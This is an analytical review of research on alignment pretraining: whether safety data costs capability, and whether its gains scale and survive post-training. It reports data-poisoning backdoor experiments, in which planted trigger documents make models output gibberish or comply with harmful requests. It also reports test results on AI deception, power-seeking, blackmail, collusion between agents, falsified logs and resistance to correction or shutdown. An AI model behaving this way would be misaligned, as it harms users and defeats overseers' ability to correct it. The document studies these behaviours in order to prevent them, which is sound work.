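| Benchmark | Safe-only score (%) | Safety data from the start | After 20% | After 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.6 | −1.9 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
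| GSM8K | 4.9 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.8 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| PIQA | 75.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 6.0 | +6.7 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande | 59.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Average | 36.1 | +1.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 |

The model trained with safety data from the start gained a total of 8.0 points across the seven benchmarks. TriviaQA and GSM8K together gained 9.2, so the other five lost a combined 1.2. Without TriviaQA, the average gain would be about 0.2 points. The case that safety data improves capability therefore rests almost entirely on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

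The TriviaQA gain is too large to be sampling error. A natural explanation is that the safe-only model was never trained on the flagged documents, so it missed facts that appeared mainly in them, while the other models were trained on rephrased versions. Maini and colleagues had warned that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual coverage. If this explanation is right, the safety data restored facts that the filter had removed.

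The explanation doesn't fit every result. The model that switched after 60% of training then trained on 240 billion tokens of the new mixture, yet it did no better on TriviaQA than the safe-only model. Facts may need more repetition than that, or one of these scores may be unusual, since the capability results appear to come from a single training run per start time.

TriviaQA accuracy is also unusually sensitive to the choice of training documents. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens of web text scored 48.8% on TriviaQA when researchers chose documents resembling TriviaQA, and 15.6% when they chose documents resembling HellaSwag. A change of a few points on TriviaQA could therefore come from the choice of documents, without any special effect of safety content.

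#### The missing baselines

The capability table compares safety measures only with each other, because even its safe-only model was trained on filtered data. It has no model trained on the unfiltered web data that a developer would otherwise use. Maini and colleagues included that baseline when they tested the same kind of data, and they reported no loss in capability, which suggests that the true loss is near zero.

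The safe-only model was also a weak baseline for safety. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on mathematics and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on raw data and 43.8% for the one trained only on the safest text. It fell to 33.6% when they added rephrased harmful text, to 25.1% with refusals as well, and to 20.0% with articles on ethics. Because deleting harmful text made the model less safe, almost any use of that text would look good compared with deleting it.

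The quality of the synthetic text is another possible cause of the gain. Sam and colleagues attribute their capability results to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic data, and rephrasing training text can improve capability even when the rephrasing has no safety purpose. For example, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in the web corpus Nemotron-CC are rephrased text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus without further filtering averaged 64.9% on ten benchmarks, against 63.3% for a model trained on a similar corpus without rephrased text. The two corpora also differ in how their makers removed duplicates and test questions, so rephrasing may explain only part of the gap.

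To isolate the effect of the safety content, Sam and colleagues would have needed a model trained on an equal amount of harmless text, rephrased by the same program in the same formats. Its score would be S_c in the sum above. Starting the safety data earlier also increased its amount, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the safest models were not the ones with the most safety data. That reply works for safety but not for capability, because GSM8K scores rose steadily with the amount of synthetic text.

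Adding documents about well-behaved AI hasn't improved general capabilities either. Tice and colleagues describe the loss as marginal and hope that minor changes to the method will fix it.

### Why quality filtering helps small models

Developers have long filtered web text for quality, which also removes some harmful text. Sam and colleagues note that filtering for educational content tends to lower toxicity, though some harmful documents remain. Quality filtering can't be relied on to improve safety along with capability, however. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents in their corpus rated higher in quality than average, so a quality filter would keep many of them.

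Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the usual kind of quality filter. Developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, then keep the fraction of the web that scores highest. The score of a document x is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding x among the good documents and on the web. A document scores well if it is much more typical of the good set than of the web, so the filter mostly removes text that looks like ordinary web pages.

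For 350-million-parameter models, a stricter filter generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for most of the good sets, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the good documents. The filter favoured the part of the good set least like the web, which was also the part most like the benchmarks. So some of the gain from quality filtering comes from specialising in the kind of text benchmarks use.

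*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 10%. Training on these documents matched the benchmark performance of training on all the text with 4.7 times the compute. But on a separate collection of 39 benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 44.2%, while one trained on data from an ordinary quality filter scored 46.3%. A gain on standard benchmarks can therefore hide a loss on others, which is another reason to distrust a small negative tax measured on seven benchmarks.

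Small models also benefit from quality filtering for more legitimate reasons. A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the web, so it can choose better text without training on less. Clean text may also be easier to learn from. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that if training were perfect, a model meant to predict messy text would do best when trained on messy text, so any advantage of clean data in that case must come from the difficulty of learning.

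A third reason is limited capacity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by three Stanford researchers, includes a simple mathematical model of it. Suppose a corpus mixes several unrelated prediction tasks, and a linear model has room for only r of them. Its lowest possible error is

$$\text{error} = \sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here ρ is the number of independent patterns in the mixture, and σ_j measures the importance of pattern j, in decreasing order. A model with too little room drops the weakest patterns. If the corpus contains a lot of junk, patterns in the junk can rank above useful ones and displace them. Once r reaches ρ, the sum is zero, and the junk no longer displaces anything. A language model is far more complicated, but the result makes it plausible that filtering helps small models but not large ones.

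### Looser filters for larger models

The best filter does seem to become looser as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the researchers compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC. Keeping 3% was best below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training compute, 10% was best around 10²², and 30% beyond 10²³. They fitted a curve to the best percentage, F, as a function of compute, C:

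$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

By this formula, developers should double the percentage of text they keep for every 16-fold increase in compute. The percentage reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a tenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that the Stanford researchers cite for frontier pretraining. That is a long extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the formula mostly to models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, and they caution that another curve might fit better near 100%. They also found that the best percentage rose much more gradually when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer.

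*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested whether using no filter might eventually be best. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive used in most pretraining corpora. They trained models of increasing size on this sample and five filtered versions, repeating the text as often as needed. The filters kept the following shares of the tokens.

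| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Documents with common English words | 50.4% |
| Documents without much repetition | 45.3% |
| English documents | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, a standard set of cleaning rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier and removes duplicates | 2.1% |

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on the first four filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training. The researchers measured loss on three other collections of text. Scores on easy benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

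The DCLM-Baseline version had only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair test. The researchers therefore expanded it to 100 million, but the unfiltered sample still performed better.

They also added web documents with the words in random order. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of the scrambled text than without it, probably because related words still appeared in the same document.

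These samples were small, and filtering kept its advantage for longer with larger ones. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a web archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. They compared only those two datasets at larger scales, so the estimate doesn't apply to stricter filters.

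That is 2,000 times the frontier figure they cite. At their assumed 600 tokens per parameter, it implies a model with around 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole archive about 40 times. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and they expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce.

The estimates of 4 × 10²⁵ and 10³⁰ operations differ partly because the two studies measured the value of different stages of filtering. One study used Nemotron-CC, which had already been cleaned, while the Stanford experiment started from raw pages in every language.

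### What this means for safety filters

Safety filters remove much less text than quality filters. O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged about 8% of documents, and their classifier with a less cautious threshold removed under 1%. The Stanford researchers' quality filters removed between half and 98% of the tokens. A safety filter therefore can't reproduce the main benefit of quality filtering, which comes from keeping only a small, select part of the web. It is also unlikely to greatly reduce general capability at any scale, because nearly all the text remains.

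The Stanford researchers' theory helps with the smaller effects. They model a large, well-trained network as answering a question by weighing up the relevant documents it has read. If a share P of that evidence supports the right answer, filtering lowers the loss on the question by

$$\Delta = -\log\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{k_{\text{wrong}}}{k_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

where k_wrong and k_right are the shares of wrong and right evidence that the filter keeps. Filtering helps only if it keeps less of the wrong evidence than of the right. A safety filter selects by subject or tone, so on most questions it should keep about the same share of each, and Δ will be close to zero.

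Filtering could harm capability on neighbouring subjects. Suppose that 90% of the evidence on a biology question is right, and that a filter keeps half of the right evidence, mostly found in scientific papers, but 80% of the wrong evidence, mostly found on forums. The loss then rises by about 0.06. Even a perfect filter, which removed all the wrong evidence and nothing else, would lower the loss by only 0.11. The researchers' brief search of Common Crawl suggests that filtering would help little on factual subjects, because documents supporting the correct answers to exam questions outnumbered those contradicting them by at least ten to one.

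The formula also suggests why filtering might change a model's disposition even when it can't improve its knowledge. If stories about AI mostly show it misbehaving, they are like wrong answers to the question of how an AI should act. P is then low, so filtering could help a lot. No one has tested this extension of the theory, and the benefit would be in alignment, not capability.

Harmful text may also be more useful for training than the junk text in these experiments. In Longpre and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models, a toxicity filter lowered question-answering scores, while a quality filter that removed more text raised them. If removing toxic text already hurts a model of that size, a safety filter may not improve general ability at any amount of compute. The Stanford experiments didn't test this, and they covered only one standard type of model, without post-training.

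### The claims that hold up

The best-supported claim is that rewriting harmful text preserves more capability than deleting it. Sam and colleagues' TriviaQA result is consistent with this, though only at 1.7 billion parameters. The advantage over deletion could grow with scale, since larger models learn more from text that a filter would discard. But larger models should also learn more from the original harmful text, so scale wouldn't give rewriting an advantage over leaving the text unchanged.

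A developer that has run out of web text has a better reason to expect a gain, because rephrased documents add training material. According to the Stanford researchers, synthetic text may only raise the amount of compute at which using all the web text becomes best, if poor web text contains useful information. Synthetic text may simply be better than poor web text if the poor text mainly keeps a model from memorising its data. Either way, the benefit would come from having more good text, so a developer could also get it by rephrasing recipes or textbooks.

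Safety data might directly teach models to recognise harm. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to distinguish safe from harmful text. The classifiers did better when safety data was introduced earlier in training, especially when it included warning tags. Recognising harm is useful for moderation and for monitoring other models, but none of the seven benchmarks measures it. General rephrasing would be less likely to teach this ability.

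To test whether safety data improves general ability, researchers could train three groups of models on the same number of tokens: one on raw web text, one with harmless text rephrased, and one with harmful text rephrased as safety data. Sam and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU-hours per model, so three runs in each group would take about 45,000 GPU-hours in total. Researchers could credit the safety content with an improvement only if the models trained on it outperformed those trained on rephrased harmless text.

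## Whether alignment gains grow with model and data size

Any capability lost to alignment pretraining is easier to justify if the benefit grows with model size. Filters against dangerous knowledge became more effective as models grew, but alignment pretraining aims to shape a model's disposition, which may scale differently.

There are two reasons to expect alignment gains to grow with model size. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so a small model might learn some typical phrases from a set of documents about well-behaved AI, while a large one might learn a general rule. Some evidence also suggests that later training changes pretrained tendencies less in larger models, so a good disposition learned in pretraining would be more likely to last.

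The main reason to expect decline is dilution. A set of 500 million tokens makes up 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus but only 0.005% of a 10-trillion-token one. The larger corpus also contains more other writing about AI, including stories in which AI behaves badly.

### One method at two scales

The most direct evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who added their first-person reflections to the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

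They tested the models' values with two sets of questions. AIRiskDilemmas is a set of two-choice moral dilemmas that the training data didn't target. Its misalignment rate is the share of dilemmas in which the model picks a risky action, such as deceiving someone. Their own constitution test has 678 questions, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The hard part is the 217 questions that a small reference model mostly got wrong.

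The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of the model trained with reflections from the start of pretraining over one that had them only in midtraining and over an ordinary model that had none.

| Test | Over midtraining only, 1.7 billion | Over midtraining only, 3 billion | Over ordinary model, 1.7 billion | Over ordinary model, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
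| Constitution test, hard part | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Constitution test, all questions | 9 | About the same | 11 | 11.5 |

Starting early gave no such advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The midtrained model resisted them at least as well at both scales, and the gap between the two models hardly changed.

Part of the growth on the hard constitution questions may come from the small models' weakness. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 26% on the whole test, where guessing gives 25%. On the hard part, four of the five models scored 27–29%, and only the one with reflections throughout pretraining did better, at 35%. If a model can barely follow a question, its answers don't reveal its values, so testing larger models may expose a difference that already existed in the small ones.

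This explanation fits the dilemmas less well. The five small models had misalignment rates between 62.7% and 67.0%, but their choices weren't random. They implied nearly the same ranking of 16 values as the choices of the larger models without early reflections, with learning and creativity near the top. The two 3-billion-parameter models with early reflections put truthfulness and justice first instead, so they seem to have learned something that the small models hadn't.

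The gain was largest on dilemmas about deception, power-seeking, privacy and gaming a measure of success. On dilemmas about resisting human correction, however, the ordinary model was the least misaligned, so the 18-point average would do little to reassure a developer who cares most about keeping AI systems correctable.

The 15-point growth on the dilemmas is too large to be sampling error. With at least 586 dilemmas, its standard error would be about 4 points if all the errors were independent. By the same calculation, the 7-point growth on the hard constitution questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because every model answered the same questions.

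Neither calculation includes variation between training runs, and each growth figure depends on four models that Minder and colleagues trained only once.

Even if the growth is real, the two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused it. The larger model had 1.8 times as many parameters and five times as many tokens, so it also had more tokens per parameter. It also had a different architecture and about five times as many annotated documents (51.4 million instead of 10 million). With only two models, we also can't predict whether the advantage will keep growing, level off or shrink.

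Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion would separate the effect of model size from the effect of data size. Based on the GPU time Minder and colleagues report, doing this for both the ordinary version and the version with early reflections would take about 10,400 GPU-hours, less than they used to write the reflections.

The advantage of starting early also conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding, in models more than twice as large, that adding documents late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents resembled their test scenarios, while the reflections did not resemble the dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach behaviour in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones.

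### Resistance to later change

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back toward its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theory treats training as compression, because a model with a lower loss on a text can encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ a much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a little new data that disturbs the model. They derive

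$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". Tice and colleagues' pipeline uses 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining data and 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning data, a ratio of about 140. At that ratio, new training would worsen the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of 140 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

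To test how this changes with size, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on up to 10,000 examples of a wanted behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely. They then trained the models on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The larger models lost the wanted behaviour faster at first and then more slowly, which suggests that they quickly returned to their pretrained tendencies and stayed there. The same pattern appeared in checkpoints of TinyLlama as its pretraining data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

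The size effect is less clear in Ji and colleagues' other experiment, which compared how hard it was to train a model forward to a later stage of fine-tuning and back to an earlier one. Training back was easier in every case. The difference in difficulty was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter version in five of nine comparisons, and larger in the other four. They leave a quantitative study of the size effect to future work.

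If elasticity does grow with size, it would be harder for later training to remove a disposition learned from the pretraining data, whether good or bad. The experiments only covered behaviour that came from fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence that good dispositions from pretraining would last better in larger models.

The theory also doesn't explain why starting early should help. It treats all the data as if the model compressed it together, so a dataset's effect depends on its size and not on when the model trains on it. But when Minder and colleagues gave two models the same reflections at different points in training, one scored 19 points higher on the dilemmas.

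Ji and colleagues think that cleaning the pretraining data would make models easier to align but isn't cost-effective. That looks too pessimistic for narrow filters, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of a training run's compute.

### Share or number of documents

A developer moving to a much larger model has to decide how many alignment documents to add. If their influence depends on their share of the corpus, a corpus 20 times as large needs 20 times as many, but the same set is enough if their influence depends on their absolute number.

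Some of the best evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and used three seeds per setting.

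Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data made models of every size write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had depended on that share, it should have been much weaker on the largest model.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a different hidden behaviour. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

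The analogy with alignment documents is weak in one important respect. The trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so the rest of the corpus never contradicts what they teach. Other text about how AI behaves does compete with alignment documents, and there is more of it in a larger corpus. A crude model makes the difference clear. Suppose a developer adds n tokens of alignment documents to a corpus of D tokens, and a fraction c of the corpus is also about how AI behaves. The documents' share of the text on that subject is

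$$s = \frac{n}{n + cD}$$

For a trigger phrase, c is zero and s is 1 at any corpus size, so only the number of documents can matter. If c were 1%, 500 million tokens of alignment documents would be 9% of the relevant text in a 500-billion-token corpus but 0.5% in a 10-trillion-token one. Filtering out other discussion of AI would lower c, which might give a fixed set of documents more influence. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution.

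A disposition is also harder to learn than a hidden response to one phrase, because it has to show up in situations that no document described. Learning it may take more documents and more varied ones.

When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the hidden behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. The effect of a fixed set of alignment documents could fade in the same way during a long run, especially if the model sees them early.

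The poisoning experiments also suggest that the spacing of documents matters. Models needed more poisoned examples when each batch of training data contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, spreading alignment documents over a whole run would teach the model more than packing the same documents into a short stage. That could partly explain why early reflections worked better than late ones, though the spacing effect appeared only at high concentrations in the poisoning experiments.

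The evidence on dispositions themselves doesn't favour either a fixed share or a fixed number of documents. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same effect from a tenth of the text when they added it late, which counts against both rules. Minder and colleagues kept the share and number constant when they compared early and late reflections, and the results still differed. Between their two scales, the share of annotated documents stayed at about 10% while the number rose fivefold, so the growth in the advantage is compatible with either rule.

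The safe choice for a developer is to keep the share of alignment documents constant, since they are inexpensive to write. Keeping them varied is likely to be harder. Filling 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 37 million tokens for each of Tice and colleagues' 2,671 scenarios, so a developer would need many more scenarios to avoid repetition.

### Measuring the work that alignment takes

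Researchers can also study scaling by measuring how much work it takes to make models of different sizes equally safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls this the alignment burden. It is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The proposed law for each risk r is

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

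Here N is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters, and a_r and α_r are constants to be estimated. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α_r is below 1, the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget, and scaling helps. If α_r is about 1, the share stays roughly constant. If α_r is above 1, the share grows without limit, which Canale calls alignment debt. For example, if a risk takes up 1% of the budget at one size, it would take up 0.1% for a model 100 times as large if α_r is 0.5, and 10% if α_r is 1.5.

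The exponent can differ between risks, so there may be no single answer to whether alignment gets harder with scale. When the burdens of several risks add up, the slope of the total on a logarithmic plot is a weighted average of their exponents:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \sum_r w_r\,\alpha_r, \qquad \frac{d\alpha_{\text{eff}}}{d\ln N} = \mathrm{Var}_w(\alpha) \ge 0$$

Here w_r is the share of the total burden that comes from risk r, and Var is the variance of the exponents under those weights. Because a variance can't be negative, the slope never falls as models grow, and the fastest-growing risk eventually dominates. Suppose 90% of the burden on a small model comes from a risk with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% from one with an exponent of 1.5. The slope of the total is then 0.6, but it rises to 1.4 in a model 100 times as large. A researcher who studied only small models would wrongly conclude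 that scaling helps in large ones too. The result depends on each burden following an exact power law, which real risks may not do.

Canale preregistered two sets of measurements, making the analysis plan public before the results were known. The first reanalysed existing data on text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters that were trained to withstand adversarial attacks. The second was a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same fine-tuning recipe at every size. It covered false answers, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses), stated dispositions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and a planted backdoor.

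The table gives the exponents for compute. Canale classified a risk only if its whole interval lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
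| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not estimable | | Undetermined |

The result on dispositions is the most relevant to alignment pretraining. Untrained models of every size gave the risky answer 37–48% of the time. By the fitted law, the 72-billion-parameter model needed about a thirteenth as many training examples as the 0.5-billion-parameter one to reach the 5% target. Each example took 144 times as much compute, in proportion to the model's size, so total compute was about 11 times as high.

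This advantage may not continue. The slope rose with size, and an exploratory fit put it at 0.99 for the largest model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. At that size, alignment might only be keeping pace. Canale repeated the test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.30, which rose to 0.85 without the smallest model. The smallest models lost general ability while they were being corrected, which made them look harder to align relative to the larger ones.

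The questions also offered only two answers, so they measured what the models said they would do. Baines and colleagues' charter experiment showed that a model can endorse a rule in conversation and break it in practice.

A risk can become more common as models grow and still be easy to correct. The untrained models agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed fewer corrective examples than the smaller ones. The backdoor was harder to remove, and it survived at four of the five sizes tested when the safety training didn't include the trigger. This suggests that a tendency hidden from a model's developers could persist even if they can easily correct the visible ones.

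All of these measurements start from finished models, so they don't show what alignment pretraining would change. The framework does suggest a way to find out. Researchers could measure the burden for models trained with and without alignment documents. If the constants are a and α without the documents and a′ and α′ with them, the ratio of the two burdens is

$$\frac{B'(N)}{B(N)} = \frac{a'}{a}\,N^{\alpha'-\alpha}$$

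If alignment pretraining lowers only the constant a, it saves the same fraction of the work at every size. That fraction grows with scale only if the exponent also falls. To estimate an exponent, Canale recommends at least five model sizes covering a hundredfold range. Minder and colleagues had two sizes, which differed by a factor of 1.8.

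## Whether alignment gains survive heavier post-training

Developers who train larger models usually also do more post-training, so a good disposition learned from pretraining data has to survive more later training. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts mathematics or coding tasks and a program rewards answers that pass its checks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that AI companies are rapidly scaling up this kind of training and adding more varied tasks. An alignment gain measured after light post-training may therefore shrink or vanish in a commercial model.

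### After light post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety preference pairs. They then repeated the two-option scenarios with an HHH system prompt, an opening instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Before post-training, the rates were 9% and 45%, so the gap narrowed from 36 points to 25.

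This is only one point on a curve. Suppose, hypothetically, that each further round of post-training of the same size shrank the gap by the same fraction. After n rounds the gap in points would be

$$g_n = 36 \times \left(\frac{25}{36}\right)^n$$

That gives a gap of 17 points after two rounds and 6 after five. The gap could also level off, and Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity suggests that some of it would last.

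The post-training data also did little to correct the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test scenarios were about AIs that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues attribute a slight rise in misalignment after post-training in the model with aligned documents to this mismatch. It may also explain why the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option a third of the time. A developer who aimed post-training at these scenarios might narrow the gap between the two models without adding any documents to pretraining.

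Post-training can even change which model is more misaligned. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining was misaligned more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51% against 45%), but less often afterwards. When Tice and colleagues added the misaligned documents late, the damage lasted through post-training. A base model's misalignment rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will compare with other models after post-training.

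### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of the same documents with heavier post-training. Its researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini that had finished standard pretraining. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and the second on the same number about misaligned AI. The third skipped this stage.

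All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The documents did not measurably reduce capability on GPQA Diamond or Codeforces. The table shows the alignment results.

| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Either kind against no documents |
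|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scenarios from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents better | Aligned documents better, misaligned documents worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, with one win each on the other two | Both kinds at least as good on every test |
| Agentic tests, in which the model takes actions | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

The differences on the multiple-choice scenarios were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the questions from a textbook, which the documents did not cover. All three versions also scored much higher than Tice and colleagues' models, which left less room for the documents to help.

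The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models and deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use. The version with aligned documents did better than the one with misaligned documents on a blackmail scenario but worse on difficult questions about human well-being, where the latter did best of all the versions. On the agentic tests, the version with aligned documents was the most aligned on a task about colluding with other agents and one about falsifying logs, but the least aligned on one about verifying long documents.

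Both kinds of document helped in the chat tests, but the experiment can't show whether they did so by making alignment more prominent or simply by adding training, because the third version had no additional text. A version trained on 340 million tokens of ordinary documents would have controlled for the amount of training.

Alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, although the training tasks were unrelated to safety. OpenAI's researchers concluded that, outside the multiple-choice scenarios, additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. They called the experiments preliminary and said that 340 million tokens might be too few, or that adding documents earlier might have a more lasting effect.

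### A few conflicting examples

In September 2026, Baines and colleagues published experiments testing what happens when post-training conflicts with the documents. They used the fictional shipping charter, and compared data-matched controls with models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow it. Their main experiments used three base models, with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, and between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of documents. These doses include repeats. Each model saw its documents four times, so a dose of 190 million tokens contained about 47.5 million tokens of distinct text.

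The next stage was 100 million tokens of general instruction training, about a tenth of what the open OLMo 3 models get in post-training. The last stage was 8,192 examples of the dispatching task in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In another version, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit.

The table shows how often each model followed the charter in new cases where the two motives conflicted. It includes a smaller 4-billion-parameter model that was tested separately.

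| Model size | Document tokens | No conflicting examples: charter documents | No conflicting examples: control | 164 conflicting examples: charter documents | 164 conflicting examples: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| 110 billion | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
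| 110 billion | 1 billion | 89% | Not run | 17% | Not run |

The documents had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model at any dose. They raised charter-following by 32 to 53 percentage points in the larger models, but the conflicting examples removed nearly all of the gain. After those examples, the largest model's rate was only 4 points higher with five times as many document tokens. Each model was trained only once per condition, and the 27-billion-parameter controls ranged from 26% to 43% across four doses of ordinary text, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a real effect.

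Baines and colleagues give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. The number of examples, 164, is safer to cite. At 300 to 1,200 tokens each, the examples should total about 49,000 to 197,000 tokens, which fits the two larger figures and makes the smallest slightly too low. Only the dispatcher's answers, about 2% of each example, counted toward the loss, so the model was trained to predict roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of conflicting data.

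So few tokens could have such a large effect because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the conflicting examples could train the model to follow one over the other. Conflicting examples also had a large effect on models that had never read about the charter. When Baines and colleagues used 164 examples that favoured the charter instead, the 110-billion-parameter control model's rate of following it rose from 37% to 77%.

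The effects of documents about dispatchers who maximise profit held up better against conflicting examples. The 110-billion-parameter model trained on these documents chose profit 92% of the time, and 46% after 164 examples that favoured the charter. It still chose profit more often than the charter (38%), although Baines and colleagues describe the result as a reversal. After the same examples, the control model chose profit only 9% of the time. Without conflicting examples, the control models mostly preferred profit, so the effects of documents may last better when they agree with a tendency the model already has. Only the largest model showed this resistance, and it had a single run.

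The documents themselves did little damage to capability. Training the 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of them left its MMLU scores largely unchanged and lowered its IFEval scores slightly, and the model refused somewhat more harmless requests.

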